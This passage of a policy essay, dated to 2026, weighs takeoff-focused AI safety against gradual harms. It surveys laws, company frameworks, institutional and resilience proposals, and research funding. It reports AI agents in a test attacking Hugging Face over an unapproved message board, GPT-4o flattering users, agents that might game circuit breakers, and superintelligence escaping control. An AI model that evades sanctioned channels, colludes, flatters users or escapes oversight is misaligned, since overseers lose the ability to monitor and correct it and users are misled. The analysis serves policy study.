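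The regulation also weakened one general protection. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who worked with AI understood it well enough, but now they only have to take measures that support this understanding. However, the regulation also banned AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, with effect from 2 December 2026. The ban applies to developers who intend this use and to those who could foresee it and failed to take reasonable precautions. European lawmakers were responding to "nudification" apps already in wide use, so it is hard to argue that they were preparing only for a takeoff.

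### Companions and managers

China has gone further than the EU in regulating emotional attachment to AI. Its rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. ByteDance and Alibaba planned to disable custom human-like agents before then, according to the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (July 2026).

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules telling companies not to design services to replace people's social lives or make users dependent. Companies would have to watch for signs of addiction and remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use. The draft would also require a security assessment once a service had a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, a threshold based on reach, not computing power.

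This shows that a government can write rules against slow, personal harm. But such rules can also be dangerous, because a company that monitors users' emotions to protect them collects very sensitive information, and the Chinese state already has extensive access to private data. Kulveit and colleagues warned that a government protecting people from manipulative AI could gain more control over them, and these rules could have that effect.

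American states have chosen lighter rules for companion chatbots. Since November 2025, New York has required companies to respond to signs that a user is suicidal and to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a person. California's law, in force since January 2026, also requires companies to have a plan for responding to suicidal users, and to regularly remind users they know are children to take a break. People injured by a violation of California's law can sue the company. This right works well for scattered harms, because an injured person does not have to show that 50 others were injured in the same incident.

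The reminders may help someone who is unsure whether a chatbot is human, but they will probably do less for a user who knows it is a machine and prefers its company anyway. The laws also concentrate on crises and children, so they may never apply to an adult who slowly gives up friends or important decisions.

Other laws cover the use of software to dismiss workers. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that lead to illegal discrimination in decisions such as hiring, discipline and dismissal. Employers must also tell workers when they use AI in these decisions. California's legislature passed a stricter bill in 2025 that would have barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers, but the governor vetoed it. From January 2027, the state's privacy rules will require notice when software largely replaces a person in such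 decisions, and in many cases a way to opt out or appeal.

EU data protection law gives people a general right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions made entirely by software. The EU has a stricter rule for people who find work through apps, such as delivery riders. Only a human may decide to suspend or terminate their accounts, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to put this into national law.

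A company might try to avoid such rules by having someone sign whatever the software recommends. In a related 2023 case about the German credit agency Schufa, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the result. The ruling makes a token signature less useful as a legal defence, though a court still has to find out how much the person signing really decided.

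| Law | When it applies | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large training runs | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large training runs | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU systemic-risk duties | Large training runs, or designation | In force |
| EU bans on manipulation and social scoring | Prohibited practices | In force |
| EU high-risk duties | Uses such as hiring and credit scoring | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
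| China's rules on human-like AI | Kind of service | In force |
| Companion chatbot laws in California and New York | Kind of service | In force |
| Illinois employment law | Decisions about workers | In force |

The charge that AI safety work prepares for the wrong kind of event doesn't hold for the laws in the second half of this table. They don't depend on the prospect of superintelligence, and most of their rules would make sense even if AI never improved again. Some are late, narrow or difficult to enforce, but those faults are different from preparing for the wrong kind of event.

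### The dangers that companies track

AI companies also publish their own safety frameworks. In most of them, the company promises to add safeguards or stop if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold. SB 53 gives these promises some legal force by requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, while the White House accord is voluntary.

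Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI's ability to improve itself. An earlier version also included persuasion, but OpenAI removed it and said it would address it through other policies, including limits on political campaigning. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm is "instantaneous or irremediable".

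That last condition is some of the clearest evidence for the critics' view of how the field prepares. A harm that builds up slowly qualifies only if people could not undo it. The early stages of gradual disempowerment would not qualify because people could still reverse them, and by the time they could not, a safeguard in the next model might be useless. OpenAI's reason is understandable, since a company can correct many slow problems after release, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o's flattery, but only if somebody is looking for them. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face attack.

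Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction and added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. Its threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. Anthropic's policy, which it rewrote in February 2026, focuses on weapons, sabotage by AI systems and the automation of research. The company addresses manipulation in Claude's constitution and usage rules, not in the part of its policy that governs catastrophic dangers.

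The EU's voluntary code of practice for the most advanced models, which dates from July 2025, narrows some of these differences. Every company that signs its safety chapter must assess four risks: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. By signing, OpenAI agreed to assess harmful manipulation in Europe, three months after dropping it from its own list of risks.

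Even a threshold for manipulation would miss many harms, because it applies to unusual persuasive power, which developers can test in experiments before release. GPT-4o flattered people without unusual persuasive power, and nobody was misusing it. The damage came from a fairly ordinary weakness in a product with hundreds of millions of users. To detect such harm, a company would have to keep studying its users after release, as Sharma and colleagues did with Claude. It would also have to promise in advance to act on what it found.

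### Harms that no rule covers

Laws about particular uses come much closer to covering gradual disempowerment than the frontier laws do, but they apply to one decision or one product at a time. If all 100 automating firms obeyed every rule described here, they would warn their workers, check their software for discrimination, and have a manager review each dismissal. Each firm would still lose 2, because none of these laws makes a firm pay for the costs it imposes on the others.

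The bank that stopped training loan officers is a more hopeful case. Credit scoring of individuals is a high-risk use in the EU, so from December 2027 such a bank will need staff who are competent to oversee the software and can overrule it. That should slow the loss of skill. But the EU does not require the bank to be able to run its loan department without AI, which would take more than one person who can recognise a bad recommendation. Lending to companies is also not on the list of high-risk uses.

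The largest gap is governments' own use of AI. Kulveit and colleagues feared that rulers would listen less to citizens once machines could replace soldiers and officials. The EU act will apply to many civilian offices, but it exempts AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The California and New York laws exclude lawful activity by the federal government from their definitions of catastrophic risk. A government could therefore replace most of its army with machines without breaking any of these laws.

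## Institutions and resilience as alternative preparations

Evans and colleagues think the need for new institutions is most urgent in government itself. They expect AI to help decide prison sentences and benefit claims, and they propose that other AI systems check it, working for different branches of government and built around different values. A labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring software for discrimination, and a court's AI might check whether another agency's risk scores are constitutional. Without such systems, they warn, financial regulators will be relying on business graduates with spreadsheets to catch AI trading systems that collude.

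Other critics put more weight on resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb harm from AI and recover. Institutions and resilience should both be judged by the test the critics apply to AI safety, which is whether a preparation still works if a different event happens.

### Roles instead of good character

Evans and colleagues base their case for institutions on history, arguing that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of connecting minds, not from better individual ones. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups. Language let each generation build on what the last had learned, and writing, law and bureaucracy stored knowledge outside individual minds. A Sumerian scribe who recorded grain deliveries didn't have to understand the economy his records helped run. On this account, language models, which learn from a vast store of human writing, are the next step.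 Evans and colleagues expect intelligence to keep growing in this way, as a city does.

Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over a few million years, so individual minds improved too, even if living in groups was the reason.

They use this history to propose what they call "institutional alignment". A courtroom works because judge, lawyer and juror are defined roles with rules, and it can survive a bad judge. AI agents could have roles too. In a company, one agent could propose payments, a second approve them and a third audit the accounts, with no agent allowed to do two of these jobs. An agent trying to steal would then need help from the others.

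How much this protects the company depends on how differently the agents fail. Suppose two checkers each miss one fraudulent payment in 20. If their mistakes are independent, one fraud in 400 gets past both. If both run on the same model and have the same blind spot, one in 20 still gets past both. Jurors have different upbringings, but a thousand copies of a model have all had the same training. Giving the copies different instructions about what to value might not remove the blind spots they share.

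### Does a reasoning model contain a society?

Evans and colleagues also rely on an experiment that two of them helped to run. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to several ordinary models and to two that write out their working before they answer, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. Another AI system then marked where the working read like a conversation.

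In its working, DeepSeek-R1 was 34.5 percentage points more likely than the most closely related ordinary model to pose a question and then answer it, and 21 points more likely to switch to another point of view. Both figures are adjusted for the greater length of DeepSeek-R1's working. When it had to rewrite a sentence, for example, one "voice" suggested a phrase and another objected that it added an idea the original lacked. The count of voices is rough. Given transcripts of human debates without the speakers' names, the AI judge matched words to the right speaker 82% of the time with two speakers and 69% with four.

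To find out whether the conversation helps, Kim and colleagues altered a smaller model's internal activity while it solved number puzzles, such as using arithmetic to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. When they strengthened a pattern of activity that goes with expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!", accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. When they pushed it the other way, accuracy fell only slightly, to 23.8%. Other conversational patterns, chosen at random, helped much less when strengthened. Strengthening the surprise pattern also made the model check its answers more often, though the researchers estimate that habits like checking explain only part of the gain.

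They then trained a small model on the same kind of puzzle and rewarded it for correct answers in the right format, but not for conversation. Its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%, and its reasoning came to include more questions and disagreements. A version first trained on examples of dialogue learned faster than one first trained on monologues about the same problems. After 40 rounds of training, their accuracy was 38% and 28% respectively. The version trained on neither eventually caught up with the one trained on dialogue.

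This is decent evidence that arguing with itself helps a model to reason, although the training experiments used small models and simple tasks. It is much weaker evidence about society. The voices in a model's reasoning share the same memory, and training rewards them for one joint answer. None of them has money or anything else to lose if another voice wins the argument. Courts and markets exist largely to deal with conflicts between people who do have such stakes. Kim and colleagues decline to say whether the reasoning is a discussion in a simulated group or one mind imitating a discussion.

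The experiment also measured accuracy, and a model that plans better by debating with itself could plan a fraud better too. Anyone who has to contain such a model is still dealing with a single system, however many voices take part in its internal debate. The result is therefore compatible with a takeoff by a single system, which Evans and colleagues think will never happen.

### A market that somebody can stop

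*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev et al., 2025) proposes more specific rules for groups of agents. The agents would trade with one another in a sandbox economy, a market at least partly cut off from the rest of the world. The paper notes that the degree of separation can vary, from blocking all exchange with the outside to allowing a lot of it. Without any separation, the agents would trade in the ordinary economy, which is what will happen by default.

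Each agent in the market would have an identity tied to a legal owner, so that somebody is answerable for what it does. Before taking on a risky job, it would put down a deposit, which it would lose if a reviewer found it had been negligent or malicious. Agents would also pay for the trouble they cause others. For example, filling a shared database with near-copies of existing text makes every other agent's searches slower and less accurate, so an agent would pay a high fee to add text that is 95% redundant. This is the same idea as charging the 100 firms for automating.

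Tomašev and colleagues also want circuit breakers, which would slow or halt the market if, for example, agents suddenly began dealing with one another much faster. Stock exchanges already use them. American regulators tightened their rules after the "flash crash" of 2010, when share prices plunged and largely recovered in under an hour. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the exchanges stopped trading four times, for 15 minutes each time. But in January 2016, China's new circuit breakers closed the market early twice in four days, and the regulator suspended them because investors had been rushing to sell before trading stopped. AI agents that knew the limit might do the same, which is a good reason to hide the monitoring system's details from them, as the researchers propose.

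Safety checks also cost money in such a market. If they make a careful agent 10% more expensive than a careless one, many customers will choose the careless one. Tomašev and colleagues hope that customers will pay extra for certified agents, but they admit that the risks of a complex task are hard to estimate in advance. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which divides power among agents much as a constitution divides it among branches of government, does not model this competition either. Its design also monitors only individual agents and pairs, so it cannot detect a larger group that is developing general ability. All of the roughly 719,000 pairs among 1,200 agents might look harmless even while the group as a whole develops that ability.

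Tomašev and colleagues suggest that many agents could be easier to govern than one powerful mind, because people can monitor what the agents send each other. That is true only while the agents use the channels they are given. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had been communicating on a message board that nobody had approved. Governing a group of agents this way therefore still depends on the safeguards for each agent.

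### AI as an ordinary technology

Narayanan and Kapoor would put less effort into the agents and more into protecting everything the agents might damage. *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal, but over decades. They reject the idea of a fast takeoff, arguing that a better model has little effect until somebody turns it into a product and organisations learn to use it.

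Electricity is their main example. It did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first power station, because factories gained much from it only after their owners had reorganized the buildings and the work. In medicine, mistakes slow adoption further. One company's software for detecting sepsis did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the clues it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which came too late to be useful. Even popular tools can matter less than they seem to. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

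Those figures are two years old, and AI has improved a lot since. *AI is not normal technology* raises a more basic objection: a gradual start doesn't show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. It nonetheless suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor may have the right policies for the wrong reason. If AI is abnormal, it matters even more that defenders don't slow down while attackers speed up.

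Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI's risks come mainly from its use in the world, so the speed of progress inside laboratories matters little. But the agents in the July attack were taking a test, not being used by customers. A company that builds AI can also use a new model for AI research immediately, without waiting for hospitals or factories to adapt. Slow adoption may therefore protect jobs for years without delaying a takeoff.

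In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, their follow-up for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that attackers don't have to wait for slow adoption either, so their argument about misuse relies on resilience instead of slow adoption. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot tell whether it is for marketing or theft, but a spam filter, a browser warning or a well-trained employee can stop a fraudulent email whether a person or a machine wrote it. Likewise, companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, which also guards against terrorists who have never used AI.

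They point out that for years, software has been better than people at finding certain security flaws. Anyone could download it, including criminals, but defenders used it to find and fix their own flaws first. They don't expect the next stage to be painless. Schools, hospitals and power grids often have nobody to do this work, and teenagers could knock large websites offline for a time in the early internet.

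### When one defence weakens another

Narayanan and Kapoor's most important claim is that preparing for superintelligence can make other dangers worse. If the threat is a machine that nobody can control, it makes sense to let very few organisations build powerful AI and to watch them closely. But that gives those organisations enormous power and makes everyone else depend on the same few models. A flaw in one model could then affect many users at once, just as computer worms spread so widely in the 2000s partly because so many computers ran Windows.

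A simple calculation shows why both sides have a point. Suppose 1,000 hospitals rely on AI, and any given model has a 1% chance each year of a serious fault. If all the hospitals use the same model, there is a 1% chance each year of losing all 1,000. If they are split equally among ten models with unrelated faults, the chance of at least one failure rises to almost 10%, but a failure usually affects only 100 hospitals, and the other 900 can take in the patients. Now suppose a serious fault means that a superintelligence escapes and cannot be stopped. One failure is enough to lose everything, and having ten developers instead of one makes that almost ten times as likely.

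The right number of developers therefore depends on whether failures stay local, which the two sides disagree about. But much of what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend doesn't depend on the answer. They sort resilience policies into four groups and expect three of them to help whatever happens. Policies in those three groups include protecting the free press, hiring more technical experts into government, building early warning systems and protecting whistleblowers.

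The fourth group includes releasing open models and encouraging competition, which they concede could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would go ahead cautiously and be ready to change course. This approach is reasonable for a competition policy, which a government can reverse, but it doesn't work for an open model, because nobody can recall copies once it is released.

Narayanan and Kapoor's approach also has less to offer against slow harm than against attacks. They compare self-driving cars, where companies with poor safety records lost business, with social media, where researchers still argue about what harm the companies have caused. The harm done by a flattering chatbot usually lacks the obvious cause that a crash has. If AI is a normal technology, they consider harms such as inequality and the erosion of trust more important than a takeover, though they doubt that these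 harms would end civilisation.

### Are institutions safe models to copy?

The political scientist Henry Farrell rejects both the takeoff story and the "normal technology" one. In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, Farrell (2025) compares language models to markets and bureaucracies. A price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number, and a government form records only a few facts about a person's life. A language model similarly condenses human writing. Leaving things out makes all three useful, but it can also harm people.

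Farrell borrows from the statistician Cosma Shalizi, who wrote in 2010 that the singularity had already happened and that "we call it 'the industrial revolution'". Farrell thinks it is still going on, as a "Slow Singularity" in which each new technology sets off a long struggle over who will benefit. On this view, the slow spread of AI that Narayanan and Kapoor describe is partly the result of people fighting about it.

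Farrell developed the comparison with several colleagues, including James Evans, but he trusts institutions much less than Evans does. Markets and bureaucracies bring large collective benefits, but they can also ruin a person without anyone intending it. An AI system that copied their rules could copy this indifference. Farrell proposes no safeguards himself. He wants social scientists to study how AI changes markets, government and democracy, which he says they are nowhere near ready to do.

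To keep institutions answerable to people, Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI's earnings, restricting AI systems' ownership of property, and reserving critical decisions for humans. They also want democratic decisions to become faster and more representative. AI delegates might represent people in negotiations that move too quickly for a person to follow, provided the delegates were well aligned with the people they served. In the longer term, they want research on how to keep a whole civilisation, not only its AI systems, working in people's interests.

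### What governments have paid for

Britain has one of the clearest programmes for making society more resilient to AI. The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* explained that the danger from an AI model depends on the systems around it as well as on the model itself. The institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, chose 20 projects for grants of up to £200,000 each, according to its *Strengthening AI Resilience*. The projects are meant to protect critical infrastructure and systems such as financial markets, healthcare and transport.

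Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* reports that the government started with £4 million and planned to increase it to £8.5 million, or about 12 pence for each person in Britain. The money pays for early research, so it is too soon to expect safer hospitals or banks, and the institute does not appear to have published any measured results. A convincing result might be that a hospital could treat patients for three days without its AI software, up from three hours before the project.

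The programme allows for both a fast and a slow future. The AI Security Institute's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* gives two reasons for it: the possibility of continued rapid progress in AI research and much wider use of AI within two to five years.

Kapoor and Narayanan explain why governments do so little to build resilience. A president can restrict a handful of AI companies with one order, whereas resilience requires laws, money, cooperation between many agencies, and work by thousands of hospitals and businesses. They openly acknowledge that the American government is bad at this kind of task. This is a serious weakness in their own proposal, because resilience measures can't protect people if governments can't organise them.

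### If AI improved within months

Evans and colleagues say that the next intelligence explosion will involve many minds, but it could still be fast. They describe agents that copy themselves, divide up a problem and combine the results. Copying an agent takes moments, while training a doctor takes more than a decade. If 1,000 agents doubled in number every day, there would be about a million after ten days, given enough hardware to run them. Tomašev and colleagues accept that adoption could suddenly surge if agents became very easy to connect, and that it might outpace the safeguards they propose.

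| Proposal | If AI improved greatly within months | Against gradual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Roles and mutual checks | Useful if already in place and if the checkers improved too | Useful while people hold some of the roles |
| Circuit breakers and deposits for agents | Fast enough, unless agents avoid the market | Weak, because slow change would not set off the brakes |
| Backups, DNA screening and software repair | Existing defences would help, but new ones would come late | Little effect on jobs or political influence |
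| AI taxes and democratic reform | Mostly too slow to introduce | Among the few measures aimed directly at it |

The proposals that do best in the middle column are those that people can finish beforehand and that work without a new decision. An offline backup, for example, is as useful after a sudden attack as after a slow decline in security. This is Bostrom's old argument for preparing before a takeoff, and it applies to the critics' measures as much as to the ones they criticise.

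Fixing software flaws is harder to speed up than finding them. Suppose a hospital can install 100 software fixes a month and AI normally finds 50 flaws a month in its systems. If a better model finds 500, the hospital falls behind by 400 a month, even if the model writes every fix instantly, because staff still have to check that each fix doesn't break the equipment.

Courts and regulators have the same difficulty. A judge who takes six months over a case cannot supervise agents that make thousands of deals a second. Evans and colleagues would have AI do much of the checking, which solves the speed problem but creates another.

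### Who fills the roles?

In their courtroom example, it matters little who the judge, lawyer and jurors are as long as each performs their role. Taken literally, this would allow AI systems to fill every role. The court could then follow all its rules without needing people, which is the condition Kulveit and colleagues fear.

Who sits on a jury has sometimes mattered. In 1670, a London jury refused to convict the Quaker William Penn for preaching in the street, even after the court locked the jurors up without food. A machine that did a juror's job perfectly might have applied the law as the judge explained it. The jurors protected Penn because they were ordinary citizens whom the court needed but could not fully control.

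Evans and colleagues insist that humans will remain in these institutions alongside AI, but they don't say which roles people must keep. Competition will push institutions to give AI the roles where people cause delay. A workable design would have to name the roles that only people may hold and accept the delay.

Circuit breakers might limit the harm from that delay. Software can halt a market of agents in a fraction of a second, and people can then take days to decide whether to restart it. This would work against a sudden failure, but only if society could manage without the agents in the meantime. A country that had handed its payments, hospitals and food deliveries to the agents might have to restart the market within hours, even if its human overseers objected.

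## Whether preparing for takeoff takes effort from other harms

Emergency drills in hospitals, studies of flattery and better-sealed test environments all need money and skilled people's time. Some critics say that fear of a takeoff has led people to spend too much of both on preparing for one. These critics have to show that much of the effort goes to preparing for a sudden takeoff, and that some of it would otherwise have gone to reducing gradual or social harms. For example, if a donor moves money from malaria nets to takeover research, research on chatbots loses no funding.

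### What safety researchers publish

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed the academic literature to find out what AI safety researchers work on. They searched Web of Science and Scopus for papers on AI or machine learning that used a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", then followed citations from 11 influential works to find papers the databases had missed. Of the 2,783 papers they found, they kept the 383 that were mainly about AI, gave safety as a reason for the work, and offered something useful beyond a single application.

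They sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as when an image classifier fails because some training photographs have the wrong labels. The smallest group contained the papers that directly discussed existential risk, along with work on machines that rewrite their own code or resist correction. On this evidence, most academic AI safety research looks like ordinary engineering.

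The search terms partly explain this result. Statisticians use "robust" for any method that copes with bad data, so the search was bound to find many papers about noise. It also ended in November 2023 and left out most preprints, company reports and online forums, where much of the discussion of takeoff happens. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge these gaps. Their review shows that AI safety covers more than takeover, but it can't show how researchers at AI companies and specialist institutes spend their time.

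In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies and six American universities had published between January 2020 and March 2025. They used an OpenAI model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them into eight topics. The companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models, while universities came to do most of the research on bias.

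The researchers also searched titles and abstracts for words related to high-risk uses and effects, such as "hospital", "misinformation" and "addictive". Only 4% of the company papers and 6% of the university papers matched. After dividing the credit among co-authors, they counted six company papers on behavioural risks such as persuasion and sycophancy. None of the papers they found covered addiction or relationships with chatbots.

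The 4% is a share of all the companies' papers on generative AI, not just their safety research. Only 16% of those papers concerned safety or reliability. The other 84% drew on the same researchers, so preparing for takeoff is unlikely to be the main reason that companies publish so little about addiction. Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and an ideology of existential risk, but they didn't test either explanation. A company has an obvious reason not to publish evidence that its product is addictive, whatever its researchers believe about superintelligence.

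Each study's findings depend largely on how it classifies papers. For example, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh would probably put a paper about training a chatbot to stop agreeing with false claims under "lack of control enforcement", where they put other work on human feedback. Strauss and colleagues would probably call it alignment, which they treat as research on models before release. Their keyword search would also count it as work on a behavioural risk if the abstract used the word "sycophancy", but not if it used "flattery" instead. Someone worried about takeoff could call the same paper a step towards controlling a superintelligence.

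Neither study classified papers by the kind of event they would help with. Both end before OpenAI withdrew, in April 2025, an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, and before the large studies of flattery and of Claude's conversations that followed. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a 2026 map of research directions, covers more recent work. It shows evaluations and "model organisms" (models deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study them) joining older directions between 2021 and 2024. According to the paper, though, its yearly counts reflect how thoroughly it covered each direction, not how much work people did.

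### Where the money goes

AI safety funding has grown quickly. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders, and its figures add up to about $570 million in 2025 and $1.85 billion expected in 2026. These totals are rough because many of the figures are guesses, two funders have no figure for 2025, and some money appears twice when one funder gives to another.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, provides more than half of the 2026 total. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026. Manifund's figure for 2025 is $409 million, which is $58 million higher, because it counts the total of two of the organisation's grant funds as AI safety spending.

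The bulletin doesn't divide the money between sudden and gradual events, but it contains some clues. Coefficient Giving's call for new organisations automatically filters out proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI, so a proposal to study how chatbots affect friendships might fail unless the applicant could connect it to a catastrophe. The GTR AI Safety Fund in Berlin lists AI's gradual effects on human development and social behaviour among its interests. It expects to give about $10 million in 2026, roughly 0.5% of the total, and that must also cover its other interests, including loss of control and cybersecurity.

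Other spending would help in either kind of event. The OpenAI Foundation, which expects to give $250 million, lists biological and cyber defences, the safety of models, and AI's impact on young people, and is developing a separate programme on AI's economic effects. The list of funders also leaves out foundations that pay for research on biased software or workers' rights without calling it AI safety, so it probably understates what donors spend on social harm.

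The critics are right that most of the money on this list goes to work on catastrophe. It is harder to show that this money was diverted from work on other harms, because total funding roughly tripled in a year. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, claims that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars over the next several years, but that too few people can find good projects and check them.

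A recruiter has a reason to stress the shortage of recruits, but if the shortage is real, work on takeoff would displace other work by taking up people's time rather than money. The post says a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. If she spent that year reading proposals about takeover, a good proposal about teenagers and chatbots might wait even though there was money to fund it. Experienced researchers are scarce in the same way, because a donor can triple a budget much faster than a university can train people to spend it well.

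### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

In June 2023, an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replied by suggesting that people care about both, and about how they are connected. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks present harms make distant ones unimportant, but people could agree that both matter and still have only enough attention for one.

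Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Most participants were in the United States, and some in the second experiment were British. One group read five headlines and opening passages about AI threatening humanity's existence. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

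Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were in the next ten years, and how large their impact would be. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

| Rating of immediate harms | First test | Repeat in June 2024 |
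|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one of these six changes was a fall. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Testing that many at the usual 5% level would produce three or four false positives on average even if the headlines had no effect, so they corrected for the number of tests. After this correction, the fall was just short of significant, and it disappeared in the larger repeat. The rise of 0.18 was the only change in the table that was clearly significant. Participants in every group remained more worried about immediate harms than existential ones, both about AI's capability to cause them and about their likelihood.

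The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people care less about bias or job losses. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats them as proof that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". But participants answered right after reading a handful of headlines, so we can't tell from the experiments what years of such coverage would do. Participants could also give two dangers the same high rating, whereas a committee with time for one hearing has to choose between them.

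*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments do not settle how warnings affect funding, expertise or regulators' attention. It contrasts the experiments with Domínguez Hernández and colleagues' argument that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms harder to see.

The record of governments is mixed. Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023 held four discussions of risks, and only one was about AI's effects on society. But the American executive order issued a few days earlier, which introduced the 10^26 compute threshold, also dealt with discrimination, fraud, privacy and workers' jobs. California's law on catastrophic risk took effect in the same month as its law on companion chatbots. Legislators can work on both kinds of harm, though nobody knows what they would have passed if they had never heard of a takeoff.

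*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks down the argument that existential risk distracts from present harms and questions each step. In one version, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, and the hype draws attention away from present harms. But the success of ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the fear. Even if the talk did increase hype, that alone would not show that people then ignored present harms. More plausibly, technology executives could distract from present harms by resisting regulation while promising to regulate themselves. If so, cutting research on takeoff would not stop the lobbying that causes the problem.

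### Why work on the less likely event?

Even if takeoff research takes effort from other work, that could be the right choice. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) gave a reason to work on some dangers that probably won't arrive soon. If AI as capable as people arrived within 20 years, only people already working on safety and those who joined them quickly could prepare for it. Many more people would have time to help if it arrived in the five decades after that.

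He assumed that nobody knows how hard the problem is, so that each doubling of the total work adds about the same chance of solving it. One more year of research then adds ten times as much to a problem that will get 10 years of work in total as to one that will get 100. His first model multiplies three ratios:

value of work on "soon" / value of work on "later" = (p_S / p_L) × (n_S / n_L) × (r_L / r_S)

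Here p is the probability of each case, n is how relevant today's work will be when the problem arrives, and r is the total work each problem will receive. Cotton-Barratt collected five to eight estimates of each ratio from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The middle estimates were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. The colleagues thought early AI was much less likely, but their middle estimates made extra work on it about three times as valuable.

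His second model assumes that work today attracts more work later. The comparison then depends on how much work each problem has already received, and the middle estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, so work on the later problem comes out about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the earlier one. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models.

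He warned that the estimates varied a lot, and they could support almost any conclusion. The first model gives 0.12 with the lowest estimate of each ratio and 153 with the highest. Still, the models show that a low probability isn't enough to decide where to work.

Cotton-Barratt compared AI arriving soon with AI arriving later, so his argument applies only partly to the comparison between a sudden event and a gradual one. Once a fast takeoff began, researchers would have little time to add to their earlier work. MacAskill also argues that some preparations, such as agreements to share power after AI overtakes people, are possible only before the acceleration starts.

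But the first model favours whichever problem will receive less useful work before it is too late. In 2015, that was plausibly AI arriving soon. Now that more than a billion dollars a year goes mostly to catastrophic risks, it might be the slow loss of skills or influence. Researchers could check by estimating how much useful work each problem is likely to receive while people can still change the outcome.

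### When slow harm leaves no time either

The argument about time to react also assumes that people notice slow harm while they can still reverse it. The time they have to act runs from the first convincing warning to the point of no return. If a takeoff lasts two years and the warning comes after six months, people have 18 months to act. If a profession loses its skills over 20 years and nobody measures the loss until 19 years have passed, they have only 12 months.

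The ozone layer came fairly close to this. Manufacturers had used gases called CFCs in refrigerators for over 40 years before chemists warned in 1974 that the gases could destroy ozone. British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed to limit CFCs two years later. Even so, scientists don't expect the ozone there to recover until about 2066. If CFCs had destroyed ozone a little faster, or the chemists had started a little later, the same response might have failed.

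Governments had two advantages with ozone that they may lack with AI. Scientists could measure the damage directly, and manufacturers could switch to other gases. There is no agreed measure of how much influence people have lost to AI, and companies that depend on it may have no easy substitute. Developing a reliable measure now would be the kind of early work that Cotton-Barratt's argument supports, because it would be much less useful after people had lost most of that influence.

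### Dividing a budget of 100

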